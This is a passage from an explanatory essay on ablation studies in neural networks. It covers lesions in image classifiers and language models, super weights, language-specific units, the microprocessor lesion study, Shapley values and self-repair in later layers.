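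3. **A fuller store fails sooner.** The ratio depends on the number of units left for each pair in the store. A memory with 11 pairs that has lost 80% of its input units performs as well as an intact one with 51. If two networks are otherwise alike and one has learned more, the same ablation should do more damage to that one. When a network is already close to its limit, even a small loss could cause errors. This also applies to features in superposition.

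4. **An experimenter can still remove an item along its own direction.** Removing the direction should destroy that item and cost the others about as much as removing an arbitrary unit. This works to the extent that the items' directions are nearly orthogonal, as random patterns are. If two concepts have similar directions, perhaps because they are related in meaning, removing one will also weaken the other. A failure to find a concept in any single unit is therefore no evidence that it cannot be removed.

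## What happens when units are removed from trained networks

The first three predictions of the matrix model are about the effects of damage, so an experimenter can test them by switching units off and counting the errors, without knowing which pattern of units carries a concept. In 2018 and 2019, several groups of researchers did this with networks that classify images, and the first of their results seemed to favour the matrix model.

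### Single units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, experimented on three networks at the AI company DeepMind. One read handwritten digits, one sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the largest, with 50 layers, recognised 1,000 kinds of object. The two photograph networks are convolutional, which means that they slide each of their filters across the whole image. Morcos and colleagues counted a filter's entire output as one unit, and they removed a unit by fixing its activation at zero. (Fixing it at its average did more damage in these networks.)

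Some units respond mostly to one class, such as cats. To find out whether these units matter more than the rest, Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all the other classes. The score is 1 for a unit active for only one class and 0 for a unit equally active for all classes.

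They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images rose. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the ten-class network it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less harm, although this correlation came almost entirely from the early layers. Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a shorter account for DeepMind's website, that "cat neurons" are no more important than units whose activity makes no obvious sense.

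This is what we would expect from a matrix memory, where no unit is dedicated to a single item. But Morcos and colleagues measured the error averaged over all classes, which can hide a local code. If a network has 100 classes and one unit is indispensable for cats but useless for everything else, removing it raises the average error by at most one percentage point. Removing a unit that helps every class a little could easily raise it more.

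Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore looked at each class separately. One of the networks they trained was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which learned to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. (An average fall of 0.2 points over 365 classes totals about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of it.) Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

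The largest fall in accuracy among 365 classes will be partly due to chance, and even removing a useless unit could produce one that looks bad. However, Zhou and colleagues tested 200 photographs per class, so a ten-point fall means 20 more mistakes, and the classes that suffered most were the ones we would expect from what the unit responds to. They also took each class in turn and removed the units most important to it. Removing the top five lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

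A unit's selectivity therefore predicts its importance for particular classes, but not for average performance. This contradicts the first prediction, that removing one unit harms every item slightly. The results don't fit a purely local code either, because the network still recognises many bedrooms without its bed unit, and that unit served several kinds of room. The network looks more like a store in which each item uses its own small set of scattered units and the sets overlap.

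Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found even larger differences between units in a very small network. It read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, using 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. These are some of the results for the first layer:

| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
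| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points, 6 and 8 by about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Mainly some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect on any digit |

By contrast, a matrix memory of similar size, with 20 input units and ten stored pairs, would get about 6.8% of its outputs wrong when intact and about 7.3% wrong after losing any one unit. Training made the digit network depend much more on some units than on others.

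Meyes and colleagues also damaged VGG-19, a much larger network for recognising objects. They removed groups of similar filters, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. Removing larger groups generally did more harm, in line with mass action, but removing the same share of filters did far more harm in some layers than in others. They then retrained the damaged network while keeping some of its layers fixed. Most of the lost accuracy returned after one round of training, even when 80% of the filters in a layer were gone. Testing only after retraining would have made the lost filters look unnecessary, as it would have for the visual cortex in Lashley's rats, which learned to choose light over dark after losing it.

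### Networks that have memorised more

The third prediction was that a fuller memory fails after less damage. Morcos and colleagues tested something close to this by shuffling the labels on some of the training images, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog". No rule connects such a picture to its label, so the network can only memorise the pair, much as a matrix memory stores arbitrary pairs. They trained networks with different proportions of shuffled labels, then removed more and more units in random order. Nobody can predict a shuffled label for a new image, so they measured accuracy on the training images, where every network began close to 100%.

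The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. A network with more shuffled labels sometimes withstood damage slightly better than one with fewer, but the overall difference was clear in all three kinds of network.

Morcos and colleagues then trained 200 networks of the same design on the same correctly labelled photographs. The five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to this removal and accuracy on new images had a correlation of 0.914. The researchers suggested that a network that memorises its training data has to use more of its capacity than one that finds regularities in the data, so removing a random unit is more likely to impair its performance.

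The experiment with shuffled labels supports the third prediction well, because the networks differed in how much they had to store. The evidence from the 200 networks is less direct, because they were all trained on the same images and nobody measured how much of its capacity each one used.

Another experiment suggests that networks can also survive damage by keeping copies of what they have stored. In a training method called dropout, the program switches off a random share of the units at each step, so that the network learns to work without them. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network could do this by keeping just enough copies. They trained digit networks with 10, 20 or 30% dropout. The networks lost little accuracy until about the same share of units had been removed as in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels got worse much faster than those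 trained on true labels. We would expect this if the networks had a limited number of copies, whereas a matrix memory would show no such threshold at the dropout rate.

### Growing lesions in language models

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed random units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-following version of Meta's language model. They counted each row or column of the model's weight matrices as a unit, including those in its attention layers, which gives well over a million units. They tested the damaged model on general knowledge (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH500), and measured its perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

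| Units removed | General knowledge | Mathematics | Perplexity | 0.713 × *C*³² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.496 | 11.8 | 0.713 |
| 0.1% | 0.705 | 0.478 | 12.0 | 0.691 |
| 0.3% | 0.698 | 0.404 | 12.3 | 0.648 |
| 0.6% | 0.579 | 0.220 | 14.9 | 0.588 |
| 1% | 0.497 | 0.130 | 19.0 | 0.517 |
| 3% | 0.214 | 0 | 142 | 0.269 |
| 5% | 0.186 | 0 | 447 | 0.138 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 7,910 | 0.024 |

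Removing one unit in a thousand hardly matters, and the scores then decline over a range of lesion sizes instead of dropping all at once. This resembles the curve for Lashley and Wiley's rats, but the model is far more fragile. The matrix memory with 51 pairs gave only 2.3% wrong outputs after losing 80% of its input units, whereas this model could do nothing useful after losing 10%. (The general knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 0.25. A score of 0 means that the model had stopped giving usable answers.)

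One likely reason is that this model has 32 layers, while a matrix memory has only one, and damage in each layer distorts what the later layers receive. The last column of the table applies Thurstone's formula for Lashley's rats with an exponent of 32 instead of 6, where *C* is again the fraction left intact. Its values follow the general knowledge scores fairly closely, as they would if every layer had to pass on a signal and lost a little of it. But the layers add to a running list and don't simply relay a signal, and the mathematics scores fall much faster than the formula predicts, so the match with the number of layers may be a coincidence.

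Other models give different curves. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2, an early and much smaller language model, performed almost as well on most tests after losing a random 15% of its units. Masking less than 2% of the units, chosen because they belonged to ten "functional networks", did more harm. The amount removed therefore predicts the damage only when the units are chosen at random.

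Even a tiny random lesion can impair performance on a demanding task while barely affecting another. When Ji and colleagues removed 126 random units from another model, Qwen3-8B, its general knowledge score went from 0.821 to 0.824, but its mathematics score fell from 0.942 to 0.638. Perhaps small errors have more chances to spoil the answer in mathematics because the problems take longer to work through.

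*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to Lashley's, varying the size and the place of a lesion separately. It tested five models with about a billion weights each. Each lesion set 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights to zero in one weight matrix of one layer. There were seven matrices to choose from in a layer, four for attention and three for the ordinary units. The damaged models answered 20 prompts from a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Another language model checked each answer for symptoms such as repetition or drifting off topic.

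Lesions to the two kinds of matrix caused nearly the same number of symptoms per answer (1.35 for attention and 1.45 for the ordinary units), but the symptoms differed. Damage to the ordinary units more often made answers vague, formulaic or irrelevant, while damage to attention harmed fluency and word form more. Lesions in early layers mainly affected grammar and meaning, while those in later middle layers mainly affected fluency and word form. The differences were modest. Even the symptom that most distinguished damage to the ordinary units was only about two percentage points more common.

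An experimenter who only counted symptoms would have seen almost no difference between the two kinds of matrix. Lashley counted errors in a maze, so his rats with lesions in different areas may also have made similar numbers of errors for different reasons. The effects of damage could be even harder to detect in larger models. In a model with 7 billion weights, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer, and they had to damage several layers at once to produce any. A single layer is a smaller share of a larger model, and later layers may also make up for the loss.

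### A few units that everything needs

The second prediction, that the amount removed matters more than the place, fails most clearly for a few weights in language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one weight out of billions to zero can destroy a model's ability to write text, and they called such weights super weights. Earlier researchers had removed the smallest 30 to 50% of the weights in trained language models without much harm.

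In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested the effect of removing weights from ten models. In five of them, they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five models collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-1B, for example, rose 3,663-fold. In the other five, they removed the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. Those five may still have super weights, because size alone may be the wrong way to find them. Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that produce unusually large activations.

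Other researchers have found small groups of units with a similar effect. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, examined 21 models. They added random noise to the numbers that represent a text and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Working down this ranking, they kept switching off units until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 units. Removing three units from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹, while removing 45 from Qwen2.5-32B raised it only from 7 to 101.

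One of their examples involves a question about Paris. They asked a model with 70 billion weights for the capital of France while switching off its three critical units in turn:

| Critical units switched off | Probability of "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" among possible next words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.000005 | 30,698 |

In three models of about this size, removing critical units also reduced scores to zero on all seven tests, which covered science, programming, instruction following and other abilities. Because a model needs such units for every answer, testing only the question about the capital of France could wrongly suggest that the three units store that one answer.

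The units in such a group also compensate for one another. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical units and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Removing any one of them raised this to 18.5 at most, so a search that removed one unit at a time would have missed them. Removing any three raised it to 24.9 at most, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

How can a unit be vital without holding any particular knowledge? One way is by setting a scale. Many language models rescale the running list of numbers before each layer so that its typical size stays the same. If the list has *n* entries, the layer receives

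$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

Suppose a list has 4,096 entries, one of which is always 1,000 while the others are about 1 in size. Its root mean square is about 15.7, and dividing by this shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.06, the size to which the next layer's weights have adapted. If a lesion removes the large entry, the root mean square falls to about 1 and the ordinary entries reach the next layer 16 times larger. Every later calculation can then go wrong, for any text, even though the large entry was the same for every input and so carried no information about it. A unit that supplies a bias, meaning a constant that is added, can be vital for the same reason.

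Several findings fit this explanation. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 different texts through OLMo-1B and found nine weights that produced the largest activations every time. Qin and colleagues found that most of their critical units were in the matrix that writes a layer's results into the running list, where they could affect everything that follows. They argued that the units are not mere outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not outliers in scale, since a unit that sets the scale of the list would do so at any precision.

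Ji and colleagues reported evidence against the simplest version, in which these units supply one fixed number. They looked for units that were strongly active on four very different prompts, and called those whose joint removal disabled the model "keystone neurons". They found 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing them reduced all four test scores to zero, while removing 90 random units left the general knowledge score at 0.706, and removing 90 units with unusually large weights lowered it only to 0.676. Ji and colleagues then replaced the keystone neurons' activations with their averages, and the scores were still zero. If the units supplied one fixed number, the average should have worked. But the average would also have failed if their activations depended on a word's position in the text and not on its meaning. Other researchers have observed very large activations that always appear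 at the same positions.

A zero on every test can also exaggerate what the model has lost. Removing the keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B reduced all four test scores to zero but raised its perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, so it could evidently still predict ordinary text quite well. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the super weights of OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from under 10 to about 42,000, so it could no longer write. But it could still choose the right answer from four options on 60.5% of school science questions, compared with 73.3% before and about 25% for guessing. Much of what it knew about science must have survived.

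Training experiments give another reason to distinguish how important a weight is from how much it stores. Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve OLMo-1B's accuracy on the same science questions by training only its 4,096 largest weights, the group in which they expected to find super weights. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.2%. The weights where damage is most serious were therefore poor ones to use for new learning.

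Keystone neurons might also explain part of the damage from random lesions, if losing a few of them is enough to cause harm. A random 1% of the units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about a 60% chance of including at least one of the 90, and a random 3% has about a 94% chance. Repeating each random lesion many times would help to distinguish this explanation from the gradual weakening of a distributed store. Gradual weakening should affect every repetition about equally, whereas the occasional loss of keystone neurons should leave some models nearly normal and others badly damaged. Lashley's rats did not divide in this way, which was evidence against the idea that maze learning needed six small structures.

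### Sets of units chosen for one ability

Even if the units for one ability are scattered through a network, removing those units should damage that ability far more than others. Many researchers have searched for such units, usually by choosing ones whose activations differ between two kinds of text. The damage from removing these units means little by itself, because removing any large set of units does some harm.

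*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) used a test to find the 1% of units most strongly linked to each of many points of grammar. Setting these units to an average activation lowered the models' accuracy on that point by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, nearly three quarters as much. Any claim that the chosen units matter more than others therefore needs, at minimum, a comparison with **a random set of the same size**. The random units should also come from the same layers, because equal amounts of damage have different effects in different layers.

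With this control, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) found a much larger difference. It tested 5,228 of a model's 458,752 units, about 1.1%, chosen for their connection to grammatical categories such as noun and verb. Switching them off changed the category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random units in each layer. This is good evidence that the chosen units are important, but weaker evidence that they are important for grammar in particular, because a model that loses a few critical units will produce words of the wrong category even if those units aren't specific to grammar.

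**Performance on other tasks** helps to separate these possibilities. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A head contains many units, so this is a search for small components and not for single units. The experimenters chose five heads in Llama-3.1-8B and switched them off:

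| Test | Fall after removing five chosen heads | Fall after removing five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems in arithmetic (GSM8K) | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Plain arithmetic | 60.2% | No fall |
| General tasks | 1.0% | Between 0.2% and 2.8% on four tests |

Removing the chosen heads harmed arithmetic much more than removing random heads did, and it hardly affected the general tasks. Replacing their outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. These heads can't be critical in the way super weights are, since the rest of the model's abilities survived. But the experiment does not show that they store arithmetic. They might, for example, carry numbers from one place in the text to another while other parts of the model do the calculation.

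A third problem is that the experimenter may disturb the chosen units more than the random ones. Suppose one unit has an activation of 5 on French text and 0 on other languages, while a random unit stays near 1 on everything. Replacing each unit's activation on French text with its average for other languages changes the French unit by 5 and the random unit hardly at all. Changing the random units would then do less harm even if they were equally important. The remedy is **a matched change in activation**, which shifts the random units as far as the chosen ones, relative to each unit's normal variation.

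*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used all three controls. For each unit in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared the range of activations across seven languages. They assigned a unit to a language if its activations on that language overlapped little with those on any other. This gave 2,972 units across the seven languages. They then replaced the activations of one language's units with those units' average activations on the other languages, and measured how well the model predicted text.

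| Units changed | Probability of the correct next word, in the target language | In the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the target language | Fell to about 30% of its normal value | About 99% |
| Random, from the same layers, moved equally far | About 99% | About 99% |

(The table converts the paper's log-scale averages into ratios.) The same replacement also lowered the model's accuracy on two tests in the target language. On a reading test with four options, accuracy fell by 4.9 points from an average of 47 in the target language and did not change in the others. On school mathematics, it fell by 9.4 points in the target language and 0.2 in the others.

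This is strong evidence against equipotentiality among units. It is also an artificial example of what Lashley rejected in 1930, the possibility that specialised elements might be scattered through the tissue. The researchers picked out these units by their activity, not their position, as with the labelled cells in mice.

Some abilities, however, do not have their own set of units. The method found hardly any units for Chinese alone, and changing those few had almost no effect. But a set of 232 units responded to both Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters. Changing these units cut the probability of the correct next word to about 29% of its normal value in Chinese and 40% in Japanese. *CRANE* (2026) also describes the language units it found as selective but not exclusive, meaning that they matter more for one language than for others but are not used only for that language.

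The same difficulty arises with programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used an older test for units that are active much more often in one language than in the rest. For some programming languages, removing these units harmed that language no more than the others. Units specific to one language were hardest to isolate for languages such as C# and Java, which closely resemble several others.

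A badly damaged model may fail a delicate test simply because it has become worse at everything. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends two further checks: varying the size of the lesion to see whether the specific loss grows faster than the general one, and comparing lesions that make the model equally bad at predicting text. Suppose removing the French units raises overall perplexity by the same amount as removing a larger random set. If only the first lesion removes the model's French, the loss of French can't be a side effect of general damage.

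## Why removing a part can mislead about its function

If someone takes a resistor out of a radio, the radio may start to howl. The psychologist Richard Gregory used this example in *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961) to criticise the common practice of inferring a brain region's function from the effects of damaging it. The howl is what the rest of the circuit does without the resistor, so it would be a mistake to say that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. Explaining the howl requires knowing how the circuit works.

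Comparisons with random units or with other tasks can show that a unit matters more to French than to German, but not what the unit does. Researchers have therefore tried removing parts from systems whose workings they already knew or could check.

### A microprocessor without game transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used neuroscience methods to study the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who in 2002 imagined biologists shooting metal particles at identical radios to see which damage caused which fault. Engineers understand the 6502 completely, and a simulation of its 3,510 transistors can run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

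Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it in place but permanently switched on. They counted a game as disabled if the processor never drew the game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

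Someone who did not know how the chip worked might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps carry a 1 from one digit to the next, and forcing it on makes certain sums come out wrong. Donkey Kong would fail if its opening instructions depended on one of those sums, and the other two games would start normally if theirs did not. A fourth game might also fail.

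A common test for successful ablation would not catch this mistake. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts an ablation as having erased a concept if it degrades the behaviour associated with that concept and leaves other behaviours unchanged. If the three games are the only behaviours tested, removing any one of the 186 transistors passes this test. The same paper points out that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how. Similarly, if removing a unit spoils answers about Paris but not those about Rome, the unit might perform some general step that the prompts about Rome did not require.

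Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Some switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting that brightness.

Removal does work when a part's function matches something the experimenter tests. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a fictional neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers hit with hammers. The ones with no picture all have damage to the video card, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, though she still does not know how it works. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study language models can choose their prompts, which gives them more control than Jonas and Kording had with three fixed games, but processing even a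 short prompt involves many operations at once.

If removing parts of a network fails to reveal where it does something, that is not on its own evidence that the network uses a distributed code. The microprocessor's designers gave every operation a definite place, yet damaging single transistors did not reveal those operations.

### Two units and every order of removal

Removing one part at a time can also mislead us about how important a part is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagined two circuits, an OR circuit that needs either unit A or unit B to answer correctly and an AND circuit that needs both. The output is 1 if the network answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

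| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both units | 1 | 1 |
| Output without A | 1 | 0 |
| Output without B | 1 | 0 |
| Output without either | 0 | 0 |

The losses from single removals add up to 0 with OR and 2 with AND, although the output to be explained is 1 in both. (Hunter's rats, which could follow a maze by sight or by touch, are a case of OR.)

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging over every order in which the parts could be removed. For a network with *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

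$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left( \text{output just before removing } i - \text{output just after} \right)$$

With OR, removing the first unit leaves the output unchanged, and removing the second lowers it by 1. With AND, removing the first unit lowers the output by 1, and removing the second has no further effect. Either unit can go first, so in both cases each unit's value, its average effect over the two orders, is ½. The values now add up to 1, as they should, but they are the same for OR and AND, which are quite different arrangements.

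We can tell these apart by taking what the pair contributes together and subtracting what each unit contributes when the other is missing. For OR this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. For AND it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which indicates that the units work only together.

When a part has many copies, each copy's value is small. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra. The other string players cover for one who is missing, but the string section as a whole can still have a large value.

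A high Shapley value does not show that a part stores anything. Suppose that units B and C each hold a copy of a fact, and that unit A only sets the scale of the numbers passed to later layers. To answer correctly, the network needs only A and at least one copy. Removing A loses the answer in four of the six possible orders of removal, removing B in one and removing C in one. The Shapley values are therefore ⅔ for A and ⅙ for each copy. The copies get some credit, unlike when units are removed one at a time, but most of the credit goes to A, which holds nothing about the fact.

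### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two methods on a network of 19 units that played Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm selected the network's connections and their weights. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. The number of possible combinations of removed units grows quickly, from 524,288 for 19 units to about a trillion for 40, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the units.

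Single removals gave a puzzling result. Unit 0 seemed unimportant, yet cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

| Part removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unit 0, with all 11 of its connections | Almost none |
| The connection from unit 0 to itself | Large fall |
| The connection from input unit −4 to unit 0 | Almost none |
| Both of these connections | Score restored |

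Unit 0 is the output for "no action". Input unit −4 raises its activation, and unit 0's connection to itself lowers it. Without that self-connection, unit 0 is selected too often over the outputs for moving and shooting, and the player does nothing. Also removing the input from unit −4 solves the problem, and so does removing unit 0 altogether. Neuroscientists call it a Sprague effect when a second lesion reverses the harm done by the first, which was first described in cats.

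In the Shapley analysis, unit 0 ranked first among the units, and its importance came from its connection with itself. The connection from unit −4 had a large negative value because it did harm in many damaged versions of the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals gave biased results. They make a good case for the two connections, since the competition between outputs explains the values. The ranking of unit 0 is harder to interpret. Removing the unit from the intact network made almost no difference, so its high value mainly describes its role in networks that have already lost other parts. Fakhar and Hilgetag also acknowledge that a Shapley value does not show what a part computes.

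Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the units' activations, but this did not reveal the importance of unit 0 either. Lesions that changed these correlations more tended to lower the score more, and this agreement between the two measures made the results of single removals look more trustworthy than they were.

### Self-repair in language models

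Removing part of a language model can also mislead because later layers can change what they do in response. This effect, called self-repair, happens while the model processes a single prompt, without any retraining.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two quantities for each layer of a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the raw score of the predicted word. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We might expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose anything they would have used from the original output.

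Two changes in later layers explained the difference. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late layers of ordinary units, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. For middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. An experimenter who looked only at the output would therefore see less than a third of what the ablated layer had contributed. Earlier researchers had suggested that training with dropout causes networks to compensate in this way, but this model was trained without it.

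Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They also found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Different units compensated on different words. In one small model, no unit ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the words examined.

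Some of this compensation comes from the rescaling of the running list. Removing a head's output usually lowers the number by which the model divides the list, which enlarges everything left in it. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later layer reads the head's output, the score changes by

$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{original score} + \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{change in the head's direct effect}$$

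Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% difference in the divisor has offset more than half of the head's contribution, although no other part of the network behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide.

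### Backup parts or counterweights?

Removing a part can lower a score by less than the part had added, even when no other part takes over its work as the term "self-repair" suggests. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a part that adds some amount to a score and a later part that subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds, leaving a net gain of 30%. If an experimenter removes the first part, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 30% of what the first part had added.

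Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this accounts for self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two units carried much of the verdict. Giving these units their values from the opposite statement reduced the models' preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%. (This both removes the normal signal and adds the opposite one, so removing the signal alone would presumably have a smaller effect.)

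The researchers then varied the signal in these units step by step and measured how later parts responded. They described the strength of the signal with a "dose" λ, which is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is the signal for the opposite statement. For most of the later parts they tested, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

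Here "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is absent. A negative γ means the part contributes less to the right verdict when the signal is stronger, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. They found a reliable slope in 68 of 81 cases, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses between them fairly well. If the parts had stayed inactive until the signal was lost and then switched on, the graph would have had a bend.

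This is good evidence against an emergency switch, at least for this task, but it does not rule out a graded form of backup. Rushing and Nanda discuss the possibility that several heads can do the same job, and that later ones do only what earlier ones have left undone. As evidence, they report that backup heads take up the job when given the input that the main heads normally read. Such a head would also contribute more as the signal weakened, perhaps linearly. Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false verdicts and selected parts whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

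Layers also oppose one another in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the running list. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of models, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the one before had added. This pattern appeared only later in training. When the researchers changed how much one layer added, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer from such a model therefore also removes what the next layer would have corrected.

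### Self-repair and the size of the model

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with model size. Their prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads find the right name and raise its score, and others lower it. The researchers compared models from one family, all trained on the same data, after removing enough of the helpful heads in each to take away 0.5 of the right name's lead over the wrong one.

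| Model | Lead removed with the heads | Lead restored by the rest of the model | Change in the final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights | 0.5 | 0.55 | Rose by 0.05 |
| 12 billion weights | 0.5 | 0.12 | Fell by 0.38 |

The heads contributed just as much in the small model as in the large one, but anyone who judged by the final answer would conclude that they did nothing in the small model, or even did slight harm.

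Much of the difference came from heads that lower the score. In the small model, these heads normally reduced the lead by about 1.1, but they reduced it by less when the helpful heads were removed. In the large model, they normally reduced the lead by only 0.2, so weakening their effect could restore little of it. Other heads also compensated more in the smaller models.

Gupta and colleagues found weaker self-repair in larger models, though they tested only one simple task. This makes stronger self-repair a less likely explanation for why Roll and colleagues found no symptoms after damaging one layer of a larger model. McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in a model of 7 billion weights, but they removed whole layers and asked about facts. No single percentage can therefore correct the results of ablations in general.

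### How the replacement value changes the answer

The replacement value can also create effects of its own. Suppose a unit's activation *h* is always 6 on French text and 4 on other text, and a later unit computes max(0, 3 − *h*). The later unit was always at 0 during training, so training did not adjust the effects it has when active. Replacing *h* with 0 raises the later unit to 3 and produces those effects.

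We can place each form of ablation on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. If *m* is the midpoint of the two normal values, Δ is the opposite value minus the current one, and *v* is the replacement, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

On French text, *m* is 5 and Δ is −2.

| Replacement | Value | Dose | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Value from another French text | 6 | 1 | 0 |
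| Average of the two normal values | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from text in another language | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 3 |

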